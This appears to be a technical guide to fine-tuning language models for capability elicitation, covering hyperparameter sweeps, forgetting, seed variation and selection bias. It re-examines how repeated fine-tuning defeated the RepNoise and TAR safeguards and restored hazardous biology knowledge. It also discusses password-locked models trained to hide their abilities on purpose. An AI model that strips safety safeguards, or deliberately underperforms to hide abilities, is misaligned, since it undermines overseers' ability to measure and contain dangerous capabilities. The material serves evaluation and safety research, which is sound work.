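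*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B can stay accurate, or even improve, while its loss rises. The paper measures perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss per token in bits. After 20 epochs of LoRA training at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, perplexity on the GSM8K reference solutions had risen to 16, but accuracy was still above 70%. In a programming experiment, ten epochs raised perplexity from 1.66 to 4.08 and HumanEval accuracy from 37.8% to 50.6%. An evaluator who stopped training when the loss began to rise would have missed part of that gain.

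The GPQA result is weaker evidence. Accuracy rose from 5.4% to 25.0% as perplexity rose from 4.8 to 40.5, but guessing among four options would also give 25%, so the model may have learned only to choose an option.

Memorisation came with somewhat lower scores on other tests. Ruan and colleagues compared checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10 of a run at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The later checkpoint scored slightly higher on GSM8K (76.4% against 75.6%) but lower on average across six other mathematics tests (58.1% against 60.2%). It also lost more accuracy when they added a harmless opening phrase to the prompts. These differences are small, and some may be due to chance. Still, if two checkpoints have nearly the same validation accuracy, the earlier one is the better choice for a claim about the skill in general.

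### When training erodes other skills the test needs

Forgetting, the loss of abilities outside the training data, lowers an elicited score if the test also depends on those abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of MathIF, a test in which the model must solve a mathematics problem and obey an extra instruction, such as using only lower-case letters. A model that gets better at mathematics but stops following instructions can fail the whole question. In that study, SFT lowered scores on general abilities by 33.2 points on average.

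Large losses in other abilities are often avoidable. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and tested it on a range of other abilities. A lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on tool use than the best setting for that task, but 9.27 points higher on the other abilities. On chemistry questions, choosing settings by the chemistry score alone, rather than by both chemistry and other abilities, raised the chemistry score by 2.2 points and lowered the score on other abilities by 7.1. The tool-use test had only 97 items, which they used both to choose settings and to report results, so a difference of about one point on it means little.

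Questions from the American bar examination were harder to learn without forgetting. SFT raised scores on them by 23.3 points but lowered scores on other abilities by 9.9 points. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 2 points, the gain was only 7.3. Another method trains the model on its own answers, guided by a copy of the model that is given the demonstration. It produced a gain of 26.7 points and a loss of 5.4. An evaluator who finds that SFT damages a skill the test needs could try a method like this.

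The learning rate seems to matter more for forgetting than the number of epochs. Joshi and colleagues used two epochs and found that forgetting began early in training, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it. A third epoch at a low rate helped slightly but didn't match the gains from a higher rate. Kopiczko and colleagues tested much longer training and found that repeating 200 examples reduced MMLU accuracy less than the same number of steps on new examples. However, they scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and Joshi and colleagues found that tests with fixed options were fairly stable. Most of the losses came on tasks where the model has to write an answer, such as programming, mathematics and following instructions. MMLU alone could therefore miss the most important losses.

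Newer models may also be more prone to forgetting during fine-tuning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cites evidence that longer pretraining increases this forgetting and that a low learning rate only partly prevents it.

Some forgetting doesn't matter to an evaluator. Joshi and colleagues counted fewer refusals of harmful requests as a loss, which makes sense for a developer who plans to release the model. For someone measuring a dangerous ability, fewer refusals may be part of successful elicitation. The evaluator should check the skills the test needs, such as following the answer format, writing working code or using tools, instead of averaging over everything the model could do before.

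### A practical sweep

The learning rates in a search should be spaced by a constant factor rather than a constant difference, because the useful range can cover several powers of ten. A factor of about three is small enough to start with. The Gemma results at a batch size of 64 show how the search might go.

Suppose the evaluator first tries $2 \times 10^{-5}$, $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$, and gets 9.12%, 13.23% and 17.54%. The best rate is at the top edge of the grid, so the true best may be higher still. The next two rates, $6.3 \times 10^{-4}$ and $2 \times 10^{-3}$, give 20.46% and 13.33%. The best rate now has a lower score on each side. The evaluator then fills the gaps around it with $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ and $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$, which give 19.73% and 19.83%. Both are within a point of the best score, so a finer grid would gain very little. The search took seven runs,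 and stopping after the first three would have lost almost 3 points. In a real evaluation, these would be validation scores.

The number of epochs also needs tuning. The evaluator saves a checkpoint after every epoch, or after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs in a long run, and scores each one on the validation set. If the last checkpoint is the best, the run was too short. Higher learning rates lead to memorisation sooner, so after a large change in the number of epochs, the evaluator tests the neighbouring learning rates again.

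Learning rate decay makes the early checkpoints of a long run look worse than they should. With cosine decay over ten epochs, the learning rate is still about 90% of its peak at the end of the second epoch, so the weights haven't settled. A separate two-epoch run would have finished its decay by then and might score higher. Kopiczko and colleagues avoided this by training every configuration separately. It takes less compute to use the checkpoints to find a promising number of epochs, then repeat the run with a schedule that ends there.

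The curves usually show which way to go next.

| Problem | Training loss | Validation accuracy | Answers | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | Still falling at the end | Still rising at the last checkpoint | Fluent, with the old mistakes or unfinished | Raise the rate or add epochs |
| Memorised short answers | Near zero | Flat or falling | Confident and often wrong | Use an earlier checkpoint or more examples |
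| Memorised long answers | Near zero, while validation loss rises | Flat or still rising | Mostly normal | Continue only while accuracy rises |
| Overtraining | Near zero | Falls after a peak | Less accurate than at earlier checkpoints | Use the peak checkpoint, or lower the rate |
| Divergence | Jumps up and stays high | Collapses | Repeated words or nonsense | Lower the rate by a factor of three or more |

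Large differences between repeated runs are another sign that the learning rate is close to the point of divergence. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B at $3.6 \times 10^{-3}$ with a rank-8 adapter and a batch size of 16, its mathematics score averaged 26.6% with a standard deviation of 21.8 points. At $2 \times 10^{-3}$, the average was 44.0% and the standard deviation was 0.45 points.

Forgetting may not show in these curves. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and how far the weights had moved, and neither distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others. Evaluators therefore have to test the other skills directly, but a few tests may be enough. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, three tests led to the same choice of settings as the full set of nine.

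A shorter search took 4 runs, compared with 21 for the full search. It started with the smallest batch size and a learning rate in the middle of the grid, then moved to lower rates if other abilities had fallen by more than 2 points and to higher rates otherwise. It found the same settings as the full search on two tasks, but on the bar examination its combined score for learning and retention was 2.72 points lower.

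## Variation between seeds and between training code

Two runs of the same configuration rarely give exactly the same score, even at a good learning rate. The difference is sometimes only a fraction of a point, but it can be large enough to change whether a model seems to have an ability at all. An evaluator who trains only once can't tell how large it is.

### What a seed changes

A seed starts a pseudo-random number generator, which the training program uses to shuffle the training examples and fill one of the LoRA adapter's two matrices ($A$) with small random values. If the evaluator uses dropout, the program also sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero at each step. In RL, it draws the tokens of the model's answers at random. According to *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), different seeds can lead a model to write different answers and earn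 different rewards, even on the same training data. Those answers affect the next training step, so RL has a source of variation that SFT lacks.

Testing also involves random draws if the temperature is above 0. Separate seeds for training and testing let the evaluator measure the variation from each.

### Why the same seed can give different results

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, a common number format. Adding $10^{-6}$ to $10^{8}$ and then subtracting $10^{8}$ gives 0, because the small number is lost to rounding. Subtracting $10^{8}$ from $10^{8}$ first and then adding $10^{-6}$ gives the correct answer, $10^{-6}$.

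A GPU splits long sums among many small processors. In a widely used program for the attention layers, each processor adds its part of the gradient to the total as soon as it finishes. The finishing order changes from run to run, so two runs with the same seed get slightly different gradients. The program has a mode that fixes the order, but it slows the gradient calculation for attention by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues made this mode up to 1.28 times as fast by rescheduling the work.

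Tiny differences can grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing one bit of the initial weights led to a vastly different final model. But two models with very different weights may still get similar scores.

Changing the type of GPU can also change the result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that software libraries choose between several routines for multiplying matrices, depending on the chip and the size of the matrices. The same multiplication usually repeats exactly on one device but may not match on another. Number formats with fewer digits make this worse. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) give an example of a sum whose result depends on the order of addition in the 16-bit format BF16 but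 not in the 32-bit format FP32.

Even at temperature 0, a model on a shared server can give different answers to the same question, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises the lab's explanation. Each calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but the server groups a request with whatever else arrives, and a different batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, and so how the result is rounded. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because a small rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning. An evaluator who controls the machine can avoid much of this variation by keeping the batches, hardware and software the same.

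Changing the training library has larger effects than rounding. Two libraries may shuffle the data differently from the same seed, average the loss differently or mask different tokens, so "learning rate $2 \times 10^{-5}$, seed 42" can describe two different training runs.

### Published tests that changed on repetition

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) shows how much results can depend on seeds and training code. It re-examines two methods for making downloadable models resistant to harmful fine-tuning. RepNoise aims to keep a model from answering harmful requests, and TAR aims to suppress hazardous knowledge. Each method's developers had tested it by fine-tuning the protected models and measuring how much of the unwanted behaviour or knowledge came back. This test is a form of elicitation, so if the fine-tuning brings back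 less than it could, the safeguard looks stronger than it is.

The original RepNoise test had no randomness, because the code didn't shuffle the data and always chose the most probable token. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling and repeated the test five times with the same model, settings and code. The published scores fell within the range of the new runs. But at two of the learning rates, the highest harmfulness score was almost the same as the unprotected model's, so the original result was repeatable but not representative.

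For TAR, they repeated three published tests five times each. The protected model started near 25% on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the hazardous-knowledge test, about the same as guessing. Its developers had reported that two of the tests failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Again, the reported figures fell within the range of the five new runs, but the best run in every test exceeded 60%, close to the original model's accuracy without the safeguard.

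If one run in three brings back the knowledge, an evaluator who does a single run will miss it 67% of the time, and one who does five runs will miss it $(2/3)^5 \approx 13\%$ of the time.

Four other choices also changed the conclusions:

| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training code | With the same settings, a standard library gave more consistent recovery than the developers' own code for both safeguards |
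| Learning-rate schedule | One published TAR test sometimes failed, but a similar test with a different schedule recovered the knowledge consistently |
| Adapter or full weights | LoRA largely recovered the knowledge in a test where full-weight training had seemed to recover only part of it |
| Chat template and answer extraction | An early TAR model scored near 25% in the standard test but over 45% with its chat template and a reading of the full answers |

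The last result needed no fine-tuning. With the chat template, the model mostly answered in free text. First-token scoring can misjudge such answers, so Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o and people identify which option the model had chosen. The developers later released a corrected model that did not show this jump.

The training curves help explain why the TAR tests were unreliable. In two of the original configurations, the loss jumped during the first few steps, and Qi and colleagues suspect that oversized updates damaged the model. If so, some low scores came from unstable training rather than missing knowledge. An evaluator who sees the loss jump early and the scores vary widely between seeds should fix the training before interpreting the scores.

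TAR also damaged unrelated abilities. The corrected model scored 4.8% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the original. A model may therefore score low on hazardous questions partly because it often writes nonsense, and detecting this requires testing other abilities.

These are case studies of two safeguards on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, so they don't show how often other published results would change. Both safeguards try to make fine-tuning fail, and they may make runs less consistent than on an ordinary model.

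### How much ordinary runs vary

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this variation in models without special safeguards against fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of ordinary questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. For each combination of model and dataset, they used five seeds and trained for five epochs, saving a checkpoint after every epoch. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured the share that each model fulfilled.

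In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Both models were tested on the same requests, so the choice of test items can't explain the gap. Some of it may come from random sampling during decoding, because the temperature was 0.7. When Fraser and colleagues scored a single fine-tuned model five times at this temperature, its score also varied, generally more than the base model's.

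Fine-tuning made the models fulfil substantially more requests with every seed, so the main conclusion still held. Averaged over seeds, further epochs either increased the share of requests fulfilled or left it about the same. Earlier studies had disagreed about the effect of more epochs. Results differed by up to 9 points between seeds, so single runs could easily give conflicting answers.

Several 2026 studies repeated SFT with different seeds. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* trained LoRA adapters on two Qwen3 models. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* compared standard SFT with a more elaborate method on general-knowledge questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek.

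For RL, *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) and *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) each repeated GRPO three times and averaged the scores over six mathematics tests. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) repeated one RL configuration, which combined mathematics and chat, with a second seed.

| Study and training | Runs | Variation in the score |
|---|---|---|
| *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, one baseline | 3 per model | Standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 points on each test |
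| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, standard SFT | 3 | 52.0% to 52.2% |
| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, elaborate method | 4 | 66.5% to 69.9% |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, SFT | 3 | 68.7% to 76.4% |
| *Bringing Value Models Back*, RL | 3 | 49.5% to 50.2% on average; 24.2% to 26.5% on AIME 2024 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity*, RL | 3 per model | Standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 points on average |
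| *Where and What to Reward?*, RL | 2 | At most 2.1 points apart on each test, except 4.0 on GPQA |

A standard deviation between seeds of about half a point is common in this table, but an evaluator can't assume it for a new task. The two methods in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* had standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.6 points on the same test. Averages over six tests also look steadier than any one of them, because higher scores on some tests partly cancel lower scores on others.

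The Greek result is more worrying because two runs scored 76.2% and 76.4% while the third scored 68.7%. In the third run, the model also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, and its logic score fell by about 20 points. This looks more like an occasional failure than consistent variation between runs. The study also reports that changing the seed lowered a model's accuracy on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% without affecting the other classes. The model had switched to answering "unknown", so the drop is little evidence about its ability to reason.

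Runs with similar overall scores can also give different answers to the same questions. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained RoBERTa-large, an older text classifier, with five seeds. On the task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy averaged 68.4% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, but pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 21% of the items. One run's mistakes are therefore a poor guide to which questions the model can't answer.

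Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, found that the best of many BERT runs scored substantially higher than one could expect from a single run, especially with small datasets. Mosbach and colleagues (2021) also studied BERT's instability during fine-tuning. Those models were far smaller than today's, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to current ones.

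### Scoring the same model more than once

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) studied variation from testing alone in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They scored each finished model repeatedly, changing only the decoding seed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten runs. On MATH500, the standard deviation was 0.3 points over three runs.

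Test size explains much of this difference, since AIME 2024 has 30 problems and MATH500 has 500. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ and its answers are independent, the standard deviation between repeated scores is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

If the model had a 28.7% chance of solving each of the 30 AIME problems, the standard deviation of its score between seeds would be 8.3 points. The real figure is lower because the model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others. Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the score on 30 independent answers can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points, so their larger figures may be ranges.

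Many reported gains from RL were no larger than this noise. The three Open-RS models, trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, although their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on this and other tests. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, reached 37.0%, 8.3 points above that model. This gain is about three times the decoding error of the difference, so it is probably real. But each of these models came from a single training run, and repeated scoring can't show whether a second run would do as well.

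The same model's average on AIME 2024 also varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Chance explains part of this. With ten decoding runs per cluster and a standard deviation of 6 points between runs, the highest and lowest of five averages would typically differ by more than 4 points even on identical hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small.

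### Seed variation and the error of a finite test

An elicited score has two main sources of random error. One is the luck of the training run, and the other is the luck of which items are in the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds, $S$ the number of seeds, $p$ the average score and $n$ the number of test items, then the standard error of the average is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{S}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

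With a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, 5 seeds, 500 items and a score of 60%, the first term is $0.03^2/5 = 0.00018$ and the second is $0.6 \times 0.4/500 = 0.00048$. The square root of their sum is about 0.026, or 2.6 points.

| Test items | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds | Unlimited seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.7 points | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

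Going from one seed to five reduces the error in the average score a lot, but with 500 items, going from five to twenty reduces it only slightly further, because the item error of 2.2 points remains. The 2,500 marked answers from five runs on 500 items can't be treated as a test of 2,500 items, because if the 500 items happen to be unusually easy, every run scores higher.

The formula slightly overstates the error because it counts some variation twice. If a model gets an item right in some runs and wrong in others, that item contributes to both terms. A more exact version replaces $p(1-p)$ with the variance, across items, of each item's average score over the runs. If items come in related groups, the evaluator should calculate the item error from the groups instead.

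Repeated scores of the same trained model come from one training run, so counting each score separately would make three models scored ten times each look like thirty independent results. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) handles a similar case by first averaging within each seed, then calculating the uncertainty from the seed averages.

A few runs also give only a rough estimate of $s$. For the three Greek runs, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. With five runs and an estimated standard deviation of 3 points, the same method gives an interval of about 1.8 to 8.6. The method assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is doubtful if some runs collapse. A standard deviation measured on a similar task is therefore a useful check on one estimated from three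 runs.

Running more seeds doesn't correct a systematic error. If the learning rate is ten times too low, averaging twenty runs only gives a more precise estimate of performance at that poor setting. Leaked test items and a faulty marking program also affect every seed.

### Comparing models on the same items

When two models take the same test, the evaluator should compare them item by item. Hard questions lower both scores, and this shared effect cancels when one subtracts them. Let $b$ be the share of items that only model A gets right and $c$ the share that only model B gets right. The difference in accuracy is $b-c$, and its standard error from the choice of items is

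$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose A gets 300 of 500 items right and B gets 280, a difference of 4 percentage points. If both models get the same 250 items right, then 50 items are right only for A and 30 only for B. The formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points. Treating the scores as coming from separate tests would give 3.1 points, so pairing the items reduces the standard error here about as much as tripling the number of items would.

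This calculation leaves out the variation between training runs. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, a single run of each model adds an error of $\sqrt{3^2+3^2} = 4.2$ points, which brings the total error to 4.6 points, so the 4-point lead could easily be chance. With five runs of each model, the total error falls to 2.6 points. The evaluator then averages each item's results over each model's runs before comparing the models.

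A statistically significant result from one run can fail to repeat in another. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three RL runs with the same objective produced effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on one behavioural measure. Each effect was statistically significant within its own run, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared a new RL method with ordinary GRPO on AIME problems. With one attempt per problem, the new method led by 1.0 point in the main experiment but trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points with two other seeds. Its lead was more reliable with 256 attempts per problem, at 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points in the three runs.

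Using the same seeds for two training methods can also remove some chance variation from the comparison, such as the effect of a favourable order of examples. The smaller model in *The Illusion of Diversity* averaged 48.4% with GRPO and 50.6% with the new method. The standard error of the difference is about 0.44 points when calculated from each method's standard deviation across seeds, but about 0.1 when calculated from the differences between matched seeds, which were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Three pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Matching seeds is less likely to help when comparing different models, because the same random numbers then produce different adapters and answers.

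The number of runs needed rises quickly as the difference gets smaller. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, leaving item error aside. With the Greek study's seed deviation of 4.4 points, that means about 11 runs per group for a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 for 3.2 points. The researchers couldn't afford either. An evaluator in that position should report that the experiment can't separate the two models, or look for a more stable configuration.

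### The mean, the range or the best run

The mean estimates the score to expect from one training run, so it is usually the right figure for comparing models. It can be misleading if runs fall into two groups. The three Greek scores average 73.8%, which is several points away from each of them, so listing all three is more informative.

The range helps show whether training is stable, but it tends to grow with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 1.7 standard deviations for three runs, 2.3 for five and 3.7 for twenty. A 9-point range from five runs may therefore reflect about the same seed variation as a 6.5-point range from three. The standard deviation is better for comparing studies with different numbers of runs.

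The best run matters when a person can train repeatedly and recognise success. This is often true of an attacker who wants to remove a safeguard, since one working copy of the model is enough. For assessing such an attacker, the TAR runs above 60% matter more than the average. A few failed runs are weak evidence that nobody could succeed. If 45% of runs would succeed, five failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. Even twenty failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time if the success rate were 14%.

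Averaging over different configurations can hide a success in the same way. TAR's developers reported the mean of 28 fine-tuning tests in their main table, and only two of these tests used LoRA. If the other 26 had scored 25% and the two LoRA tests 60%, the mean would have been 27.5%. Adding more variants of a weak method would lower the mean further without making the model safer.

The best run can score far above the mean. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used RL with randomly assigned rewards to train a copy of OLMo-2 on arithmetic problems. The copy was saved during mid-training, the stage after pretraining, and started at 13.5%. Over 16 runs, the average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run ended at 80%. The rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, so some runs had, by chance, led the model to use its existing abilities much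 better.

Mao and colleagues define what a model can reach in essentially the same way as $S^*(B)$, so the 80% run counts only as one outcome of training 16 times and keeping the best run. Choosing the best run requires feedback about correct answers. Mao and colleagues show that picking one of eight runs conveys at most three bits of information, but even one bit can separate an excellent model from a useless one.

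An evaluator can estimate the gain from training several times and keeping the best run by taking subsets of the runs. The three Greek runs form three possible pairs, and the better scores in those pairs are 76.2%, 76.4% and 76.4%. Someone who trains twice and keeps the better run could therefore expect about 76.3%, compared with 73.8% from training once. This assumes that they can identify the better run from validation data, and the chosen model still needs a fresh test to avoid selection bias. If the person using the model could not tell a good run from a bad one, the mean is the right estimate.

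## Searching configurations and choosing the final model

A wider search is more likely to find a configuration close to the best one, but it is also more likely to include one that scores high by luck. If the evaluator scores every configuration on the test items and reports the highest score, that score will be too high on average, and the error grows with the number of configurations.

The evaluator should choose the final model on the validation set, using a rule fixed beforehand, such as highest accuracy with ties going to the shorter run. The evaluator then freezes the weights, prompt, answer extractor and sampling settings, and scores the chosen model on the test set once.

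Suppose the winning configuration scores 57% on validation and 52% on the test, so the elicited score is 52%. A drop like this is normal, because the validation score includes the luck that helped the configuration win. Testing the runner-up as well and reporting the better of the two test scores would bias the result upward in the same way.

The test score is a fair estimate of the chosen checkpoint's performance, but another run of the same configuration will probably score lower, because the checkpoint may have been chosen partly because of a favourable seed.

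### The size of the bias

If 12 configurations all have a true accuracy of 50% and each is scored on 200 items, the standard error of each score is 3.54 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 12 scores is on average 1.63 standard errors, or 5.8 points, above the true accuracy.

| Equally good configurations | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck of the best, in standard errors | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 2.12 | 2.51 |
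| Bias with 200 items | 2.0 points | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Bias with 1,000 items | 0.9 points | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The real bias is smaller because all the configurations answer the same items. If the set happens to be easy, every score rises together, which doesn't help any one configuration to win. Only the items on which the models differ can do that. If the errors of any two scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the bias shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For models with the same accuracy $p$ that are both right or both wrong on a share $A$ of the items,

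$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1-A}{2p(1-p)}.$$

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers and found an average agreement of 85%, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Models from a large random search over training settings were also very similar. If the 12 configurations agreed on 85% of items, $\rho$ would be 0.7 and the bias would fall from 5.8 points to 3.2. Fine-tuned copies of one language model may agree more or less than this, and an evaluator can measure their agreement from the saved answers.

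Real differences between configurations reduce the bias further, because fewer of them are close enough to the top to win by luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true scores, $e$ the part of the error that the configurations don't share, and $\kappa$ the luck of the best in standard errors (1.63 for 12 configurations). If both vary along a bell curve, then on average

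$$\text{bias} = \frac{\kappa e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}, \qquad \text{true gain over the average configuration} = \frac{\kappa s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

With $s = 5$ points and $e = 1.94$ points (reduced from 3.54 because the items are shared), the bias is 1.1 points and the true gain is 7.6. An evaluator who knew the true scores would gain 8.1. Choosing on 200 validation items therefore lowers the elicited score by about half a point, which is a small loss for an unbiased result.

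Hu and Tang also measured the bias in a search over prompts, where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and a program kept a rewrite if it scored better on the same items used in every round. When the program selected on only 16 items, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the excess shrank to between 1 and 5 points. These figures may not carry over to fine-tuning. Rescoring on 64 fresh items removed the bias on average, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

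If no fresh items exist, a statistical correction may help. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes a leaderboard correction that resamples the test tasks and accounts for similarity between the models.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Each checkpoint the evaluator scores is another candidate, so six learning rates with six checkpoints each give 36 candidates. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run usually agree on most items, so the bias is smaller than it would be for 36 separate runs.

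*PragReST* (2026), a study that used RL to train models to understand implied meaning, is a good example of how to choose a checkpoint without using test data. The training program saved a checkpoint after every step, and a fixed rule picked the one with the highest accuracy on a separate selection set. Every checkpoint answered the same questions from this set, which had 100 examples for each type of question and shared no items with the four test benchmarks. Selection used the same automatic judge as training, so the rule may have favoured checkpoints that suited that judge, but this could not leak test answers.

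### Two studies that chose on the reported items

Greenblatt and colleagues chose the number of epochs for their password-locked models by the highest average test accuracy over three seeds. They had only three options for each task and number of demonstrations, such as 2, 4 and 8 epochs for 128 demonstrations. The test sets had about 750 to 3,100 items, so even if the errors were independent and the options equally good, picking the best one would inflate an accuracy of 50% by only about 0.8 to 1.5 points. Agreement between the models makes this bias smaller still. It is far too small to explain how the models recovered most of their hidden performance.

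A run on 512 programming demonstrations left more than 600 problems in the elicitation set unused, and these could have served as a separate validation set. Using them would probably have lowered the reported scores by less than a point.

Deeb and Roger had more options and fewer items. They chose among six learning rates and six epochs, and averaged the scores from two sets V of 157 items each. If all 36 combinations had a true accuracy of 50%, with independent errors, the bias would have been about 7 points.

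The actual bias was probably much smaller. The learning rates covered a 32-fold range, so some were surely too low or too high to give the best result, and the six epochs were successive stages of one run, so their results were not independent. If the original model went through the same search, part of the bias also cancels in the recovery rate. In the worst case, though, choosing the best of 36 independent results could by itself explain why a model that had never seen the invented birthdays scored 31.2% on them, when guessing gives 25%.

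They could have trained on three of the five folds, chosen the learning rate and epoch on the fourth, and reported the score on the fifth. This would have cut the training set from 628 facts to 471. The accuracies might have been a few points lower, but the recovery rate of 88% is high enough that such a drop would matter little. The bias turns out to be modest, but its size is worth checking because in both studies it favours the main conclusion, that fine-tuning brings hidden abilities back.

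### Has the search gone far enough?

An evaluator who has finished a search can use the same runs to estimate how much the last few trials helped. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best validation score for each number of trials, $n$. Suppose the evaluator has drawn the configurations at random and collected their validation scores. If $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of runs that scored $v$ or less, the estimate is

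$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V^*_n] = \sum_v v\left(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the best of $n$ random trials scores exactly $v$. For $n = 1$ the formula gives the plain average.

Lee and colleagues tried 12 learning rates on Gemma-3-1B at a batch size of 16, and the best score was 20.00%. These runs can serve as an example if we treat the learning rates as random draws and the scores as validation scores.

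| Trials | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula above | 11.8% | 15.6% | 18.2% | 19.4% | 19.8% |
| Average over all sets of different runs | 11.8% | 16.0% | 18.7% | 19.8% | 20.0% |

The expected score is 11.8% after trying one random rate from this range and over 18% after trying four. Going from eight to twelve adds very little. If the expected score were still rising by a point or two at twelve trials, more trials would probably raise it further, which would mean the model is under-elicited.

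*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the formula is biased towards low values. This happens because it can count the same run twice. The formula in the second row of the table avoids this by averaging the best score over every possible set of $n$ different runs.

A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one. The estimate cannot exceed the best score seen, so it levels off as it approaches that score, even if a better configuration lies just outside the range searched. Luck can also make the curve rise. With twelve equally good configurations scored on 200 items, the expected rise is up to 5.8 points. On a small validation set, the evaluator should compare the rise with what luck alone would give.

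The curve is also uncertain. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, took two samples of 25 trials from the same searches and got opposite answers about whether one type of text classifier ever beat another. They provide confidence bands that cover the whole curve. In their main example, they ran 48 random trials with DeBERTaV3, an older language model, varying the learning rate, batch size, epochs, warm-up and dropout. Accuracy was high after two to six trials. After adjusting for compute, they found weak evidence that keeping the default of three epochs worked better than tuning the number. Evaluators may therefore get better results by fixing a setting like this than by searching over it.

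### Grid, random and automated search

A grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values. It works well for one or two settings, and it makes it easy to see whether the best value lies at the edge of the range. With more settings, it repeats the same values too often. Nine runs on a grid of three learning rates and three dropout values test only three learning rates, while nine random draws test nine. If the learning rate matters and dropout doesn't, the random draws are much more informative.

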